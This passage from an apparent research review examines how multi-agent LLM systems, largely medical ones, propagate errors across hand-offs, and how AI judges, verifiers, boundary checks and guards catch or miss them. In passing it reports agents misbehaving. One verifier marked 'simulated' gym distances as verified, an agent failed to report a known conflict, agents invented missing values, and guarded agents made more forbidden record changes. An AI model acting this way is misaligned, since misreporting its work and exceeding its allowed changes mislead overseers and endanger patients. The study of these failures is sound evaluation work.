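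$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

The second checker's miss rate is 20% in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference between them. It can also raise false alarms. If it flags 6% of the system's 900 correct answers, it could add up to 54 false warnings while catching 4 more errors.

For a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, statisticians estimate the number of independent votes as

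$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models did a non-medical task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

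Ghafouri's clinical judges show a similar overlap. Combining all six raised Δ from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85.

### Using a different model

Models are particularly poor at catching their own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models check answers to questions about medical images. On average, a model accepted 71.0% of its own wrong answers. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even though they were not told which model had written each one. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again did not fix this, because the model made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

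Outside medicine, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 37 models on nine sets of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Checking by a model from another family improved results more than self-checking or checking within a family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of code and documents written by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. One review by the Claude model and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

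Different companies' models can still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two non-medical responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes. A checker's errors can also differ from other models' errors simply because it makes more of them, so adding independent votes may do little for accuracy. Adding five weak open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models alone scored 93.3%.

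Two other non-medical papers also found correlated errors across different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of TypeSafe's decision model, a different kind of judge.

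In MedGuards, mixing two models improved error localisation but not detection. Replacing one of GPT-4o-mini's two detectors and the arbiter with Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered detection accuracy from 69.5% to 67.4%. The same change in the localisation stage raised accuracy from 53.5% to 63.8%, above the 58.3% for Gemini alone.

### Using a different source or a fixed rule

The evidence for giving a checker better information is stronger. In Ghafouri's study, adding the record's responses to the agent's actions raised Δ by 0.39, far more than combining six judges did. Med-TIV's literature search produced a much smaller gain, at least on exam questions.

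A checker can also get more from the same source when it is asked a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the image question from scratch and turn any disagreement with the original answer into a specific question about what the image shows. In a new call, the model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer. The last step was to decide which answer the observation supported. With this method, the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. They were still poor checkers, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

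Fixed rules have the clearest medical evidence for reducing errors that several models miss together, although it comes from one simulated study. Adding Ghafouri's rule-based checker to the judges' majority vote raised detection from 87% to 97%, because the rules caught ignored results and orders that were never placed, which several models had missed. In the cystitis case, a rule that checked the eGFR in the original record could have blocked nitrofurantoin.

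## Where in the chain an error can still be caught

A rule that blocks nitrofurantoin at a low eGFR could run after the intake agent, just before the system sends its answer, or at every hand-off in between. Each extra check takes time and can raise false alarms, so developers have to choose where to put the checks.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that every step in a chain has to be right and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Engineers call this a series system. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, if the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole system works is the product of the chances for its parts:

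$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of three steps is right 85.7% of the time ($0.95^3$) and a chain of five is right 77.4% of the time ($0.95^5$).

Now add a checker at the end of the five steps. It repairs a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones, so the new reliability is

$$R' = R(1-d) + (1-R)c.$$

If the checker corrects half of the wrong answers and leaves all the right ones unchanged, reliability rises from 77.4% to 88.7%. If it also makes 5% of the right answers wrong, reliability rises only to 84.8%. If it makes more than about 15% of them wrong, the checker lowers reliability.

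Moving this checker earlier lets more errors through, because it can only repair errors that already exist. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) includes this limit in its mathematical model. Even a perfect checker placed before the last step leaves that step's 5% error rate unchanged. Using five checkers, one after each step and each repairing half of that step's errors, gives $0.975^5$, or 88.1%, about the same as one at the end. So the case for checking early has to be that errors get harder to recognise or repair as they pass along the chain, which this arithmetic ignores.

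The product rule can also be far too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on non-medical tasks that required calls to web services, both singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks, so the rule predicts about 35% for a chain of 20 ($0.949^{20}$), but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the end result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Wan and colleagues also think failures cluster, because a model that copes with the early parts of a task usually copes with the later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that models' accuracy changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

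Even occasional repair makes a large difference over a long run. Wang, Wen and colleagues give an invented example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run for good. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are free of errors without repair, compared with about 60% if each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error.

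### From a number to a paragraph

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors become harder to catch, using a system that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. Across 140 questions, they planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

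In one illustration, the Researcher puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, though by the example's own figures costs would have fallen by about 4%. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply-chain disruptions, and the Reviewer, which doesn't have the filing, approves the report. The wrong amount is still in the Writer's sentence, so someone with the filing could catch the error. If the Writer had kept only the percentage, a checker would have to recalculate it from two years' figures.

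All four agents used GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then checked each agent's text for suspicious claims without any source, and a program compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Text examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
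| Reviewer's final report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the fall came at the first two hand-offs, where agents turned figures into calculations and then into prose. The Reviewer changed little. At the final report, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

But a checker can also miss an error because the error is no longer in the text. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39% of the planted numbers had disappeared from the final report without any check against the source. If GPT-4o-mini dropped numbers at a similar rate, many of the errors counted as undetected were missing from the text. A dropped number can still do harm, since the conclusion drawn from it may remain. Singh and Pawar do not separate errors that GPT-4o overlooked from errors that were no longer there. They also don't report how often GPT-4o flagged correct numbers, so it is hard to judge how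 well it detected errors at any stage.

Without a source, GPT-4o could judge only whether a number was plausible. Other models had the same problem when they read the Researcher's figures. Their detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, and all of them caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts.

### Checks at every hand-off

A *boundary check* is a test applied to a message before the next agent receives it. Singh and Pawar rebuilt their system with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each hand-off. The checks were fixed programs that compared numbers with reference values. When a boundary check found a wrong number, it marked it and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

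| | No check | End check | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's two kinds of check differed in more than placement. The end check could detect an error but could not change the report, so it could not have reduced error survival however well it worked. The 2.3-point difference between an end check and no check is presumably due to chance. Singh and Pawar nevertheless describe placement as the only difference between the checks, and conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back for correction. In the first experiment, the number-matching program still found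 67.1% of the errors in the final report, so an end check that could send the report back might have removed many of them.

In medicine, a check at the end of the chain also needs to cover more than the answer. Among the errors Ghafouri planted in patient-record tasks, all 18 tenfold dose changes and half of the 60 wrong-patient errors left the agent's final answer unchanged.

Obtaining reference values is a bigger obstacle. FinanceBench, the test set, supplies the correct figures and the evidence for them. In the first experiment, the program could also consult the Researcher's text from before the error was inserted. A medical system can look up a potassium result or a recorded allergy in the patient's record, but it has no answer key for which diagnosis best explains a set of symptoms. A program that compares numbers also can't catch an omission such as the missing eGFR.

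### Why the miss rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for how many errors get through. They multiply the miss rates of the three boundary checks:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 0.106.$$

The predicted share of errors that pass all three checks is 10.6%. In the paper's results, at least one check caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the prediction. The paper instead compares the 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report, and attributes the gap to reformatted numbers. But the 16.2% doesn't measure how many errors passed all three checks, because at least 24 of the 80 errors that no check caught dropped out of the report anyway.

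As with two verification agents that share their misses, multiplying the rates works only if each rate after the first covers just the errors that the earlier checks missed. Here, all three rates are shares of the full 346 errors. The check on the Researcher's text missed 85 errors. The other two checks would have caught about 48 of those if they had worked independently of it, but together they caught five. The check on the Researcher's text had already flagged at least 174 of the 179 errors that the check on the Analyst's text caught. Both checks could catch the same error because the Analyst often kept a wrong number after the first check had flagged it.

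The full 346 is also a misleading base for judging the last check, because most of the wrong numbers were gone by then. Singh and Pawar take the check's 89.3% miss rate, which uses that base, as a sign that an error is nearly impossible to recover from once it is part of the prose. The last column below instead divides the errors caught by the errors still present.

| Text checked | Errors caught, of all 346 | Errors still in the text | Caught, of those still there |
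|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst's calculations | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer's prose | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

By this measure, the checks caught errors almost as often after figures were turned into calculations, but noticeably less often after they were turned into prose. Even that drop may be partly due to selection, since the errors that reached the Writer had already passed two checks undetected.

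Most of the benefit still came from the first check, which is a reasonable argument for checking early when errors start early. But every error in this experiment entered immediately after the Researcher, so the results don't show where to put a check for mistakes that the Analyst or the Writer makes.

### A caught error is not always a corrected one

In 87 of the 266 cases where a boundary check caught an error (32.7%), the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower consistency score to these gaps. The model that gave the score did not have the correct figures, so it would have rated a fluent report built on a false number above an accurate report with a number missing. Missing values are also dangerous in a medical chain because an agent may make them up, as the diagnosis agent that Bedi and colleagues tested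 sometimes did. The warning would therefore have to include the correct value.

The checks rejected a correct number only once in 266 interventions, but developers should not expect so few false alarms in every system. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) reports on boundary checks, developed at Elina's own company, in a simulated hospital triage system with ten agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. These checks stopped the system 22 times, and 17 of those stops were false alarms. Across all six simulated workflows, eight false alarms arose because the software mistook a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, for missing content.

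### A later agent that can see the original question

Singh and Pawar argue that a late check fails because the text no longer contains what is needed to verify the original claim. That is true for an agent that sees only the text. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a chain that solved maths word problems in four stages: extract the quantities, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. They planted a wrong intermediate result at the first stage, then showed the original problem to none, some or all of the later stages.

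With Qwen3-14B and 120 problems, accuracy after the planted error was about 21% when each stage received only the previous stage's output. It rose to 53% when the next stage after the error also received the original problem, and to 60% when all three later stages did. Access to the problem also raised accuracy on runs without a planted error, from 56.7% to 86.7%, so some of the gain was unrelated to the error. A single call to the same model scored 83.3%.

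Bu and colleagues then added an inspector to check the work. After a planted error, an inspector that could see the original problem scored 36 to 61 points higher than one that could not, depending on the model. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. On runs without a planted error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama-3.1-8B compared with having no inspector. Passing along the output of every earlier stage did not make up for withholding the problem, since that output included the error.

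This suggests that a late check can work if the checker can reread the source. Going back to the source is easier with a maths problem, which is short and contains everything needed for the answer, than with a patient's record. The models were also small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

The arrangement of the agents can have a similar effect. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment that planted faults in the instructions, tool results and evidence that agents in general-purpose systems pass to one another. Wang and colleagues, who summarise its roughly 29,000 runs, report that chains and hierarchies completed about 3% of tasks under these faults, while a flat arrangement, in which the evidence could reach an agent by another path, completed 53%. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong.

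### Contradicting evidence that nobody used

An agent may not use the evidence even when it has access to it. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The tasks were general research questions and programming, not medicine. They searched each run's *trace*, the full log of messages, tool calls and decisions, for the earliest error that led to the final failure.

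Most errors entered early. In the 88 runs whose logs had numbered steps, the median error began 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, or about two-thirds of the length of the run. The mean was 17.9 steps, because a few errors took much longer to become visible, one of them 126 steps. In ten runs, all from the same kind of system, the error occurred before the team began work. A manager agent passed its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the team answered a question the user had not asked.

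In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence had reached an agent that did nothing about it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

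In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator made a new plan based on the same false assumption as the old one. A medical system could do the same if its search for treatments failed and it searched again using the same incorrect summary.

The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the runs. It covers errors with different origins, and a verifier would need different information to catch each one. The medical examples here are invented.

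| Where the error began | Runs | A medical equivalent | What the verifier would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | Choosing nitrofurantoin with the eGFR of 28 in view | The decision against the patient's values |
| An invented fact or result | 16 | Making up a normal kidney result | Whether the value has a source |
| A corrupted hand-off | 6 | Passing on a question about a different infection | The task against the user's own words |
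| A misread or dropped observation | 4 | Leaving the eGFR out of the summary | The summary against the record |
| A defective task from the start | 2 | A question that names the wrong drug | The question against the record |

A developer who knew only that verification had failed might switch to a stronger verifier. That would not help with a corrupted hand-off if the new verifier read the same corrupted message.

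The final answer can also go wrong after the last agent has finished. A text search of all 58 logs from one system, Magentic-One, found that a content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators who labelled the logs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

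### How far to trust the 95 runs

Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated the logs, with a separate instance reading each one under written instructions. No person checked a sample of the records, so nobody knows how often clinicians or engineers would agree that a given message contradicted the error. The model rated its confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records. The researchers left one record out of the statistics because that run's answer was correct.

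Human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check of where Claude placed the first error. Claude's placement was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than theirs in 37 runs, which is not necessarily a disagreement, because Claude was looking for the first error and the labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Agreement was 66% on the short runs and 45% on the long ones, where finding the origin is harder. This check does not test the 72% and 88% figures.

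The 88% comes from a sample of failures only, which leaves out the runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction, fixed the error and succeeded. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore contradicting evidence across all runs. Agents might use such evidence in most runs and still produce a similar figure among the failures.

The finding also seems to conflict with Singh and Pawar's account, in which evidence disappears as text passes between agents. The results probably differ because the studies counted different things. Singh and Pawar's agents each saw one message, while Wang and colleagues searched whole logs. Evidence missing from the message a verification agent receives can still be in the log from a few steps earlier.

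### What medical studies would have to measure

To measure miss rates in a medical system, researchers would have to plant clinical errors after each agent in turn, not just the first. These should include omissions, lost negations and out-of-date results as well as wrong numbers. At every later hand-off, the researchers would record whether the error was still in the text and whether a check caught it. They would then calculate each check's miss rate on the errors that earlier checks had missed, and could multiply those rates to estimate how often an error gets past every check. The end check would need the same sources and the same power to correct as the boundary checks. Researchers would also have to run both kinds of check without planted errors to measure how often they raise false alarms.

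The size of an error would need a clinical measure too. Lowering an eGFR of 90 by 15% gives about 77, which is still above the NICE limit of 45 for nitrofurantoin. The same cut takes an eGFR of 50 to about 43 and rules the drug out as a first choice. Someone would also have to count how many statements in real medical answers have a reference value, because a check that compares values can't catch errors in the rest.

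A repeat of the study of failed runs would need to include successful runs and have at least two clinicians mark each log independently. The clinicians would have to note whether the contradicting evidence was in the patient's record, in the log, or in the input of an agent that could have acted on it.

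## Tests that reveal hand-off faults

Suppose a developer tests the cystitis system on 100 invented patients, eight of whom have an eGFR below 45. The intake agent never passes on the eGFR, so the system recommends nitrofurantoin for everyone. If nitrofurantoin is right for the other 92, the system scores 92%, which looks good, but the score doesn't show that all eight errors affect the patients with poor kidney function, or which agent lost the eGFR.

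Testing each agent separately also misses the fault, because the reasoning agent never receives a summary that the intake agent wrote. The developer tests the reasoning agent on 100 complete cases that include the eGFR, and it gets them all right. The intake agent's summaries pass too, because they contain no false statements. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) call this problem a "decomposition mismatch" in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers. Good results for the parts are weak evidence that the whole system works when failures arise from how the parts interact. Pugh and colleagues' health-coaching system had such a gap. Its second agent found fewer discrepancies when given the first agent's real notes than when given reference notes.

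### Replacing one message at a time

That comparison can be extended to every hand-off in a system:

1. Test each agent alone on correct input.
2. Run the whole system on questions with known answers and save every message.
3. Replace one message with a corrected version, leave the earlier steps as they were, and run the later agents again.
4. Restore the original message and do the same for the next hand-off.

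The gain from correcting hand-off $h$ is

$$g_h = \text{accuracy with message } h \text{ corrected} - \text{accuracy with the original messages}.$$

Suppose an intake agent, a retrieval agent and a reasoning agent handle 200 cases, and the reasoning agent reads both the intake summary and the retrieved passages. Tested alone, the three agents score 96%, 94% and 92%. Together they score 70%, lower than the 83% or so ($0.96 \times 0.94 \times 0.92$) we would expect if their errors were independent and nothing corrected them.

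| Run | Correct answers (of 200) | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 140 | 70% | |
| Corrected intake summary | 162 | 81% | 11 points |
| Corrected passages | 148 | 74% | 4 points |
| Both corrected | 184 | 92% | 22 points |

Correcting the summaries fixes 26 answers and makes four correct answers wrong. The developer then checks the original summaries for the 26 fixed answers. Six contain a false statement, which the intake agent's test would have caught, so these are component faults. The other 20 are accurate but lack a fact that the reasoning agent needed. They passed the intake agent's test and still caused a wrong answer, so they are hand-off faults.

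The gain from correcting the passages is less certain. With the corrected passages, 14 answers changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine.

With both corrections, the reasoning agent scores 92%, as it did in the separate test, which is expected because all its input is correct. The 22-point gain is larger than the sum of the gains from each correction alone. In 14 cases, neither correction was enough by itself. The cystitis case could be one of these if the summary omits the eGFR of 28 and the passage omits the limit of 45. Replacing one message at a time would never reveal such a case, so replacing pairs is useful too.

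The corrected message should add "eGFR 28" to the summary but not "avoid nitrofurantoin", which would give the next agent the answer. A clinician's version may also help because it is clearer, so the developer should also test a rewrite that keeps the original facts. Replaying the original messages shows how many answers change by chance. For the retrieval agent, the developer also has to decide whether "correct" means the best passages for the query it received or for the patient. The first choice tests only the search, while the second also corrects some of the errors caused by a bad summary.

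This takes a lot of work, since 200 cases with two hand-offs each need 400 reference messages. Developers outside medicine have used a less demanding variant. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes a method called REFLECT that identifies a likely cause of a failed run, patches it, and replays the run to check whether the diagnosis was right.

### Injecting faults into a medical record system

Fault injection tests a working system by deliberately breaking part of it. The largest medical example, *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026), introduces a benchmark that disturbs the responses an agent gets from a patient-record system, along with a guard to protect the agent. The study tests faults between an agent and its tools rather than messages between agents, but it is relevant to hand-offs because a retrieval agent that accepts a bad response will pass it on.

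The main experiment used 255 test tasks adapted from MedAgentBench, 60 of which required a change to the record. Zhan and colleagues assigned 806 faults of six kinds to these tasks.

| Fault | Number | What the agent encounters | How MedGuard responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | 152 | The tool rejects a search term it used to accept | Looks up the current term and repairs the request |
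| Temporary failure | 255 | A service error | Retries the read a limited number of times |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | 71 | An old result | Reads the authoritative record, including any further pages |
| Patient mismatch | 104 | Another patient's results | Checks the patient reference and reads the right record |
| Conflicting sources | 104 | A preliminary value that disagrees with the final one | Checks the source and keeps finalised results |
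| Ambiguous write | 120 | A timeout that doesn't reveal whether the change went through | Compares the record before and after |

A run counted as a *safe success* only if the answer was correct, the required changes were in the record and no forbidden change had occurred. MedAgentBench originally checked only whether the agent's request to change the record was well formed. A request that never took effect would pass that check, and so would an order the agent sent twice.

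The study includes 127,861 episodes across all its experiments, but these are repeated runs on a limited set of tasks, and the 255 main tasks cover only 88 groups of patients. The main experiment tested nine configurations of small open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. On tasks that a configuration could solve without a fault, the unguarded agent failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault. MedGuard raised safe success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

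| Model | No fault, unguarded | Fault, unguarded | Fault, guarded | Gain on tasks it could otherwise solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with thinking | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 points |

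The first three columns of percentages cover all tasks, so subtracting one from another does not give the last column. The last column gives every task equal weight, however many faults it had. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gain across all tasks could be due to chance.

### How the guard checks reads and writes

MedGuard is a layer of software between the agent and the record system. When the agent requests a laboratory result, MedGuard fetches the authoritative version, follows links to further pages, and checks that each result is for the right patient and test. It keeps only results marked as final, amended or corrected. It can't supply a requirement that the agent omitted, so if the agent doesn't request an eGFR, or doesn't specify the latest one, MedGuard won't do so for it.

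Writes are harder because an agent that sends an order and gets a timeout can't tell whether the order went through. If it did, sending it again creates a duplicate. If it didn't, moving on leaves the patient without the order. MedGuard therefore lists the equivalent records before the write and again after the timeout:

- If there is exactly one new record, it treats the write as complete.
- If there is none, it sends the write once more.
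- If there are several, or the check fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

In the 60 cases where the write had gone through before the timeout, Qwen3-8B with thinking created five duplicates by itself and 51 when ordinary software retried the write. With MedGuard, neither it nor any other configuration created duplicates.

The comparison works only if new records are visible immediately and no other person or program is writing to the record. When Zhan and colleagues hid a completed write from the guard's check, all four models failed in all 60 cases. When another program added an equivalent record at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B's successes rose from 3 to 60 out of 120 cases, so it still failed in half. In real hospitals, several people and programs often write to the same record.

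Zhan and colleagues also tested whether agents could do MedGuard's checks from instructions, by giving them the same tools and a checklist for verifying patients, evidence and writes. MedGuard scored 14 to 19 points higher than the checklist for three of four models. When every run was limited to 12 tool calls, MedGuard still improved the same three models by 14 to 21 points over unguarded agents, so extra calls don't explain the benefit. But on 100 read-only questions from another set of hospital records, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

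### When the guard does harm

Forbidden changes sometimes became more common even as safe successes increased. Among the 202 faults per configuration on tasks that required a write, the number of runs with a forbidden change fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. A model that completes more actions has more chances to complete a wrong one. These increases would not appear in a benchmark that counted only successes.

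Test results also depend on where the fault is injected. In the standard test, the guard's first call could receive the temporary error, so the agent's later request avoided it. When the researchers injected the error into the agent's request instead, GPT-OSS-20B scored 2.75 points lower with the guard than without it.

In the most instructive failure, MedGuard itself removed information. On one set of tasks, adding MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5-9B's successes from 481 to 297 of 732 runs with faults, and from 125 to 69 of 138 runs without faults. The record system had returned detailed messages explaining what was wrong with the agent's search, but MedGuard replaced them with a general notice that verification had failed. The agent then repeated the invalid search without making the required change. All 290 newly failed runs fitted this pattern. Zhan and colleagues did not test a version that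 kept the original messages, so it is unknown how many runs that would save. A developer who adds a check to a hand-off should rerun the cases that worked before.

### Intervening in a simulated consultation

Another kind of test measures how the outcome changes when a message is added to a conversation. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) turned 214 MedQA cases into simulated consultations, with GPT-4.1 playing every role. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could request test results from a measurement agent. It could then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. Another agent, which knew the correct diagnosis, played the human who intervened.

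The doctor agent gave its best diagnosis after every turn. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity between consecutive diagnoses and called the 10% of turns with the largest changes "fault points". The name is a little misleading, because a doctor who learns something important should change the diagnosis. Many of these turns came early in the conversation with the patient or at turn 11, when the specialist joined, so at least some of the instability occurred just after a hand-off.

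At a fault point, the intervening agent suggested a category of disease to the doctor. A correct suggestion raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, or to 60% when it came with reasons. An incorrect suggestion lowered accuracy to 48%, with or without reasons. The paper's tests of biased suggestions used 50 cases and had the same baseline. If these figures come from the same cases, the gains are three and five cases and the loss is one. Liu and colleagues call the effects nearly symmetrical, but a loss of one case is hard to distinguish from no effect.

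Misleading suggestions did much more damage in a smaller test on 25 cases that had a fault point in both parts of the consultation. The baseline in that test was 60%.

| Suggestion, without reasons | Patient conversation only | Specialist conversation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Incorrect | 32% | 40% | 40% |

The largest fall in accuracy is 28 points, or seven cases. The abstract puts the damage from incorrect or biased interventions at no more than 6%, which doesn't fit these results. The paper also describes the specialist conversation as more fragile, but accuracy fell further when the incorrect suggestion came during the patient conversation.

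The suggestions also changed how the agents worked. After an incorrect suggestion, the doctor agent ordered more tests and disagreed more with the specialist. After a correct one, it tended to settle on a diagnosis earlier and sometimes skipped the specialist. These shortcuts are harmless when the suggestion is right, but a real person who intervenes won't always know the answer.

Liu and colleagues list no ablation that makes the same suggestions at randomly chosen turns, so it is unclear whether fault points are more vulnerable than other moments. The test also can't locate a hand-off fault, because a correct suggestion brings in outside knowledge and may improve the answer even when every earlier message was complete.

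### Classifying failures from traces

A developer can also start from the log of a run that has already failed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a list for this purpose, called MAST, which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. Experts read 150 logs and agreed closely on the labels (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the list to 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems that worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks, none of them medical.

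Problems with the system's design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and problems with checking the result 23.5%. In one example of an agent withholding information, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the login required a phone number but did not report the conflict, and the login failed.

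These shares don't measure what proportion of failures each group caused, because one trace can contain several types of failure, and some of them may have made no difference to the answer. A type can also have several origins, as Wang and colleagues found with "incorrect verification". MAST is most useful for sorting many failures so that a developer can see which hand-offs to examine first. Its results may not apply to medical systems, which differ in design and tasks.

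### Finding the responsible agent and step

The Who&When benchmark tests whether a method can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the decisive step in each of its 184 failed runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) traces these runs to just two frameworks running on GPT-4o. The count of 127 systems is presumably higher because one framework, CaptainAgent, assembles a new team for each task.

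A language model then searched for the mistake in one of three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. In May 2025, the best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent usually acts more than once. If an intake agent omits the eGFR from its first message and the model selects its second message as the mistake, the model has identified the right agent but the wrong step.

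Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task, beat larger general models on Who&When. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is "nearly saturated" on the benchmark's single-agent runs and therefore tests only on 1,750 of the multi-agent runs. Runs that involve hand-offs thus remain a useful test.

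Who&When Pro also has a better basis for its labels. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed, so the responsible step is known rather than judged (*ReCast*, 2026). This is the reverse of replacing a faulty message with a corrected one. However, every run has exactly one inserted error, whereas ordinary runs often have several errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another collection in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. If an answer goes wrong only when two faults both occur, as in the 14 invented cases above, no single step is solely responsible.

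Attribution scores also need a suitable baseline. If most decisive mistakes in a test set occur near the start, a program that always picks an early step will score well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports each method's gain over a guess based on position alone.

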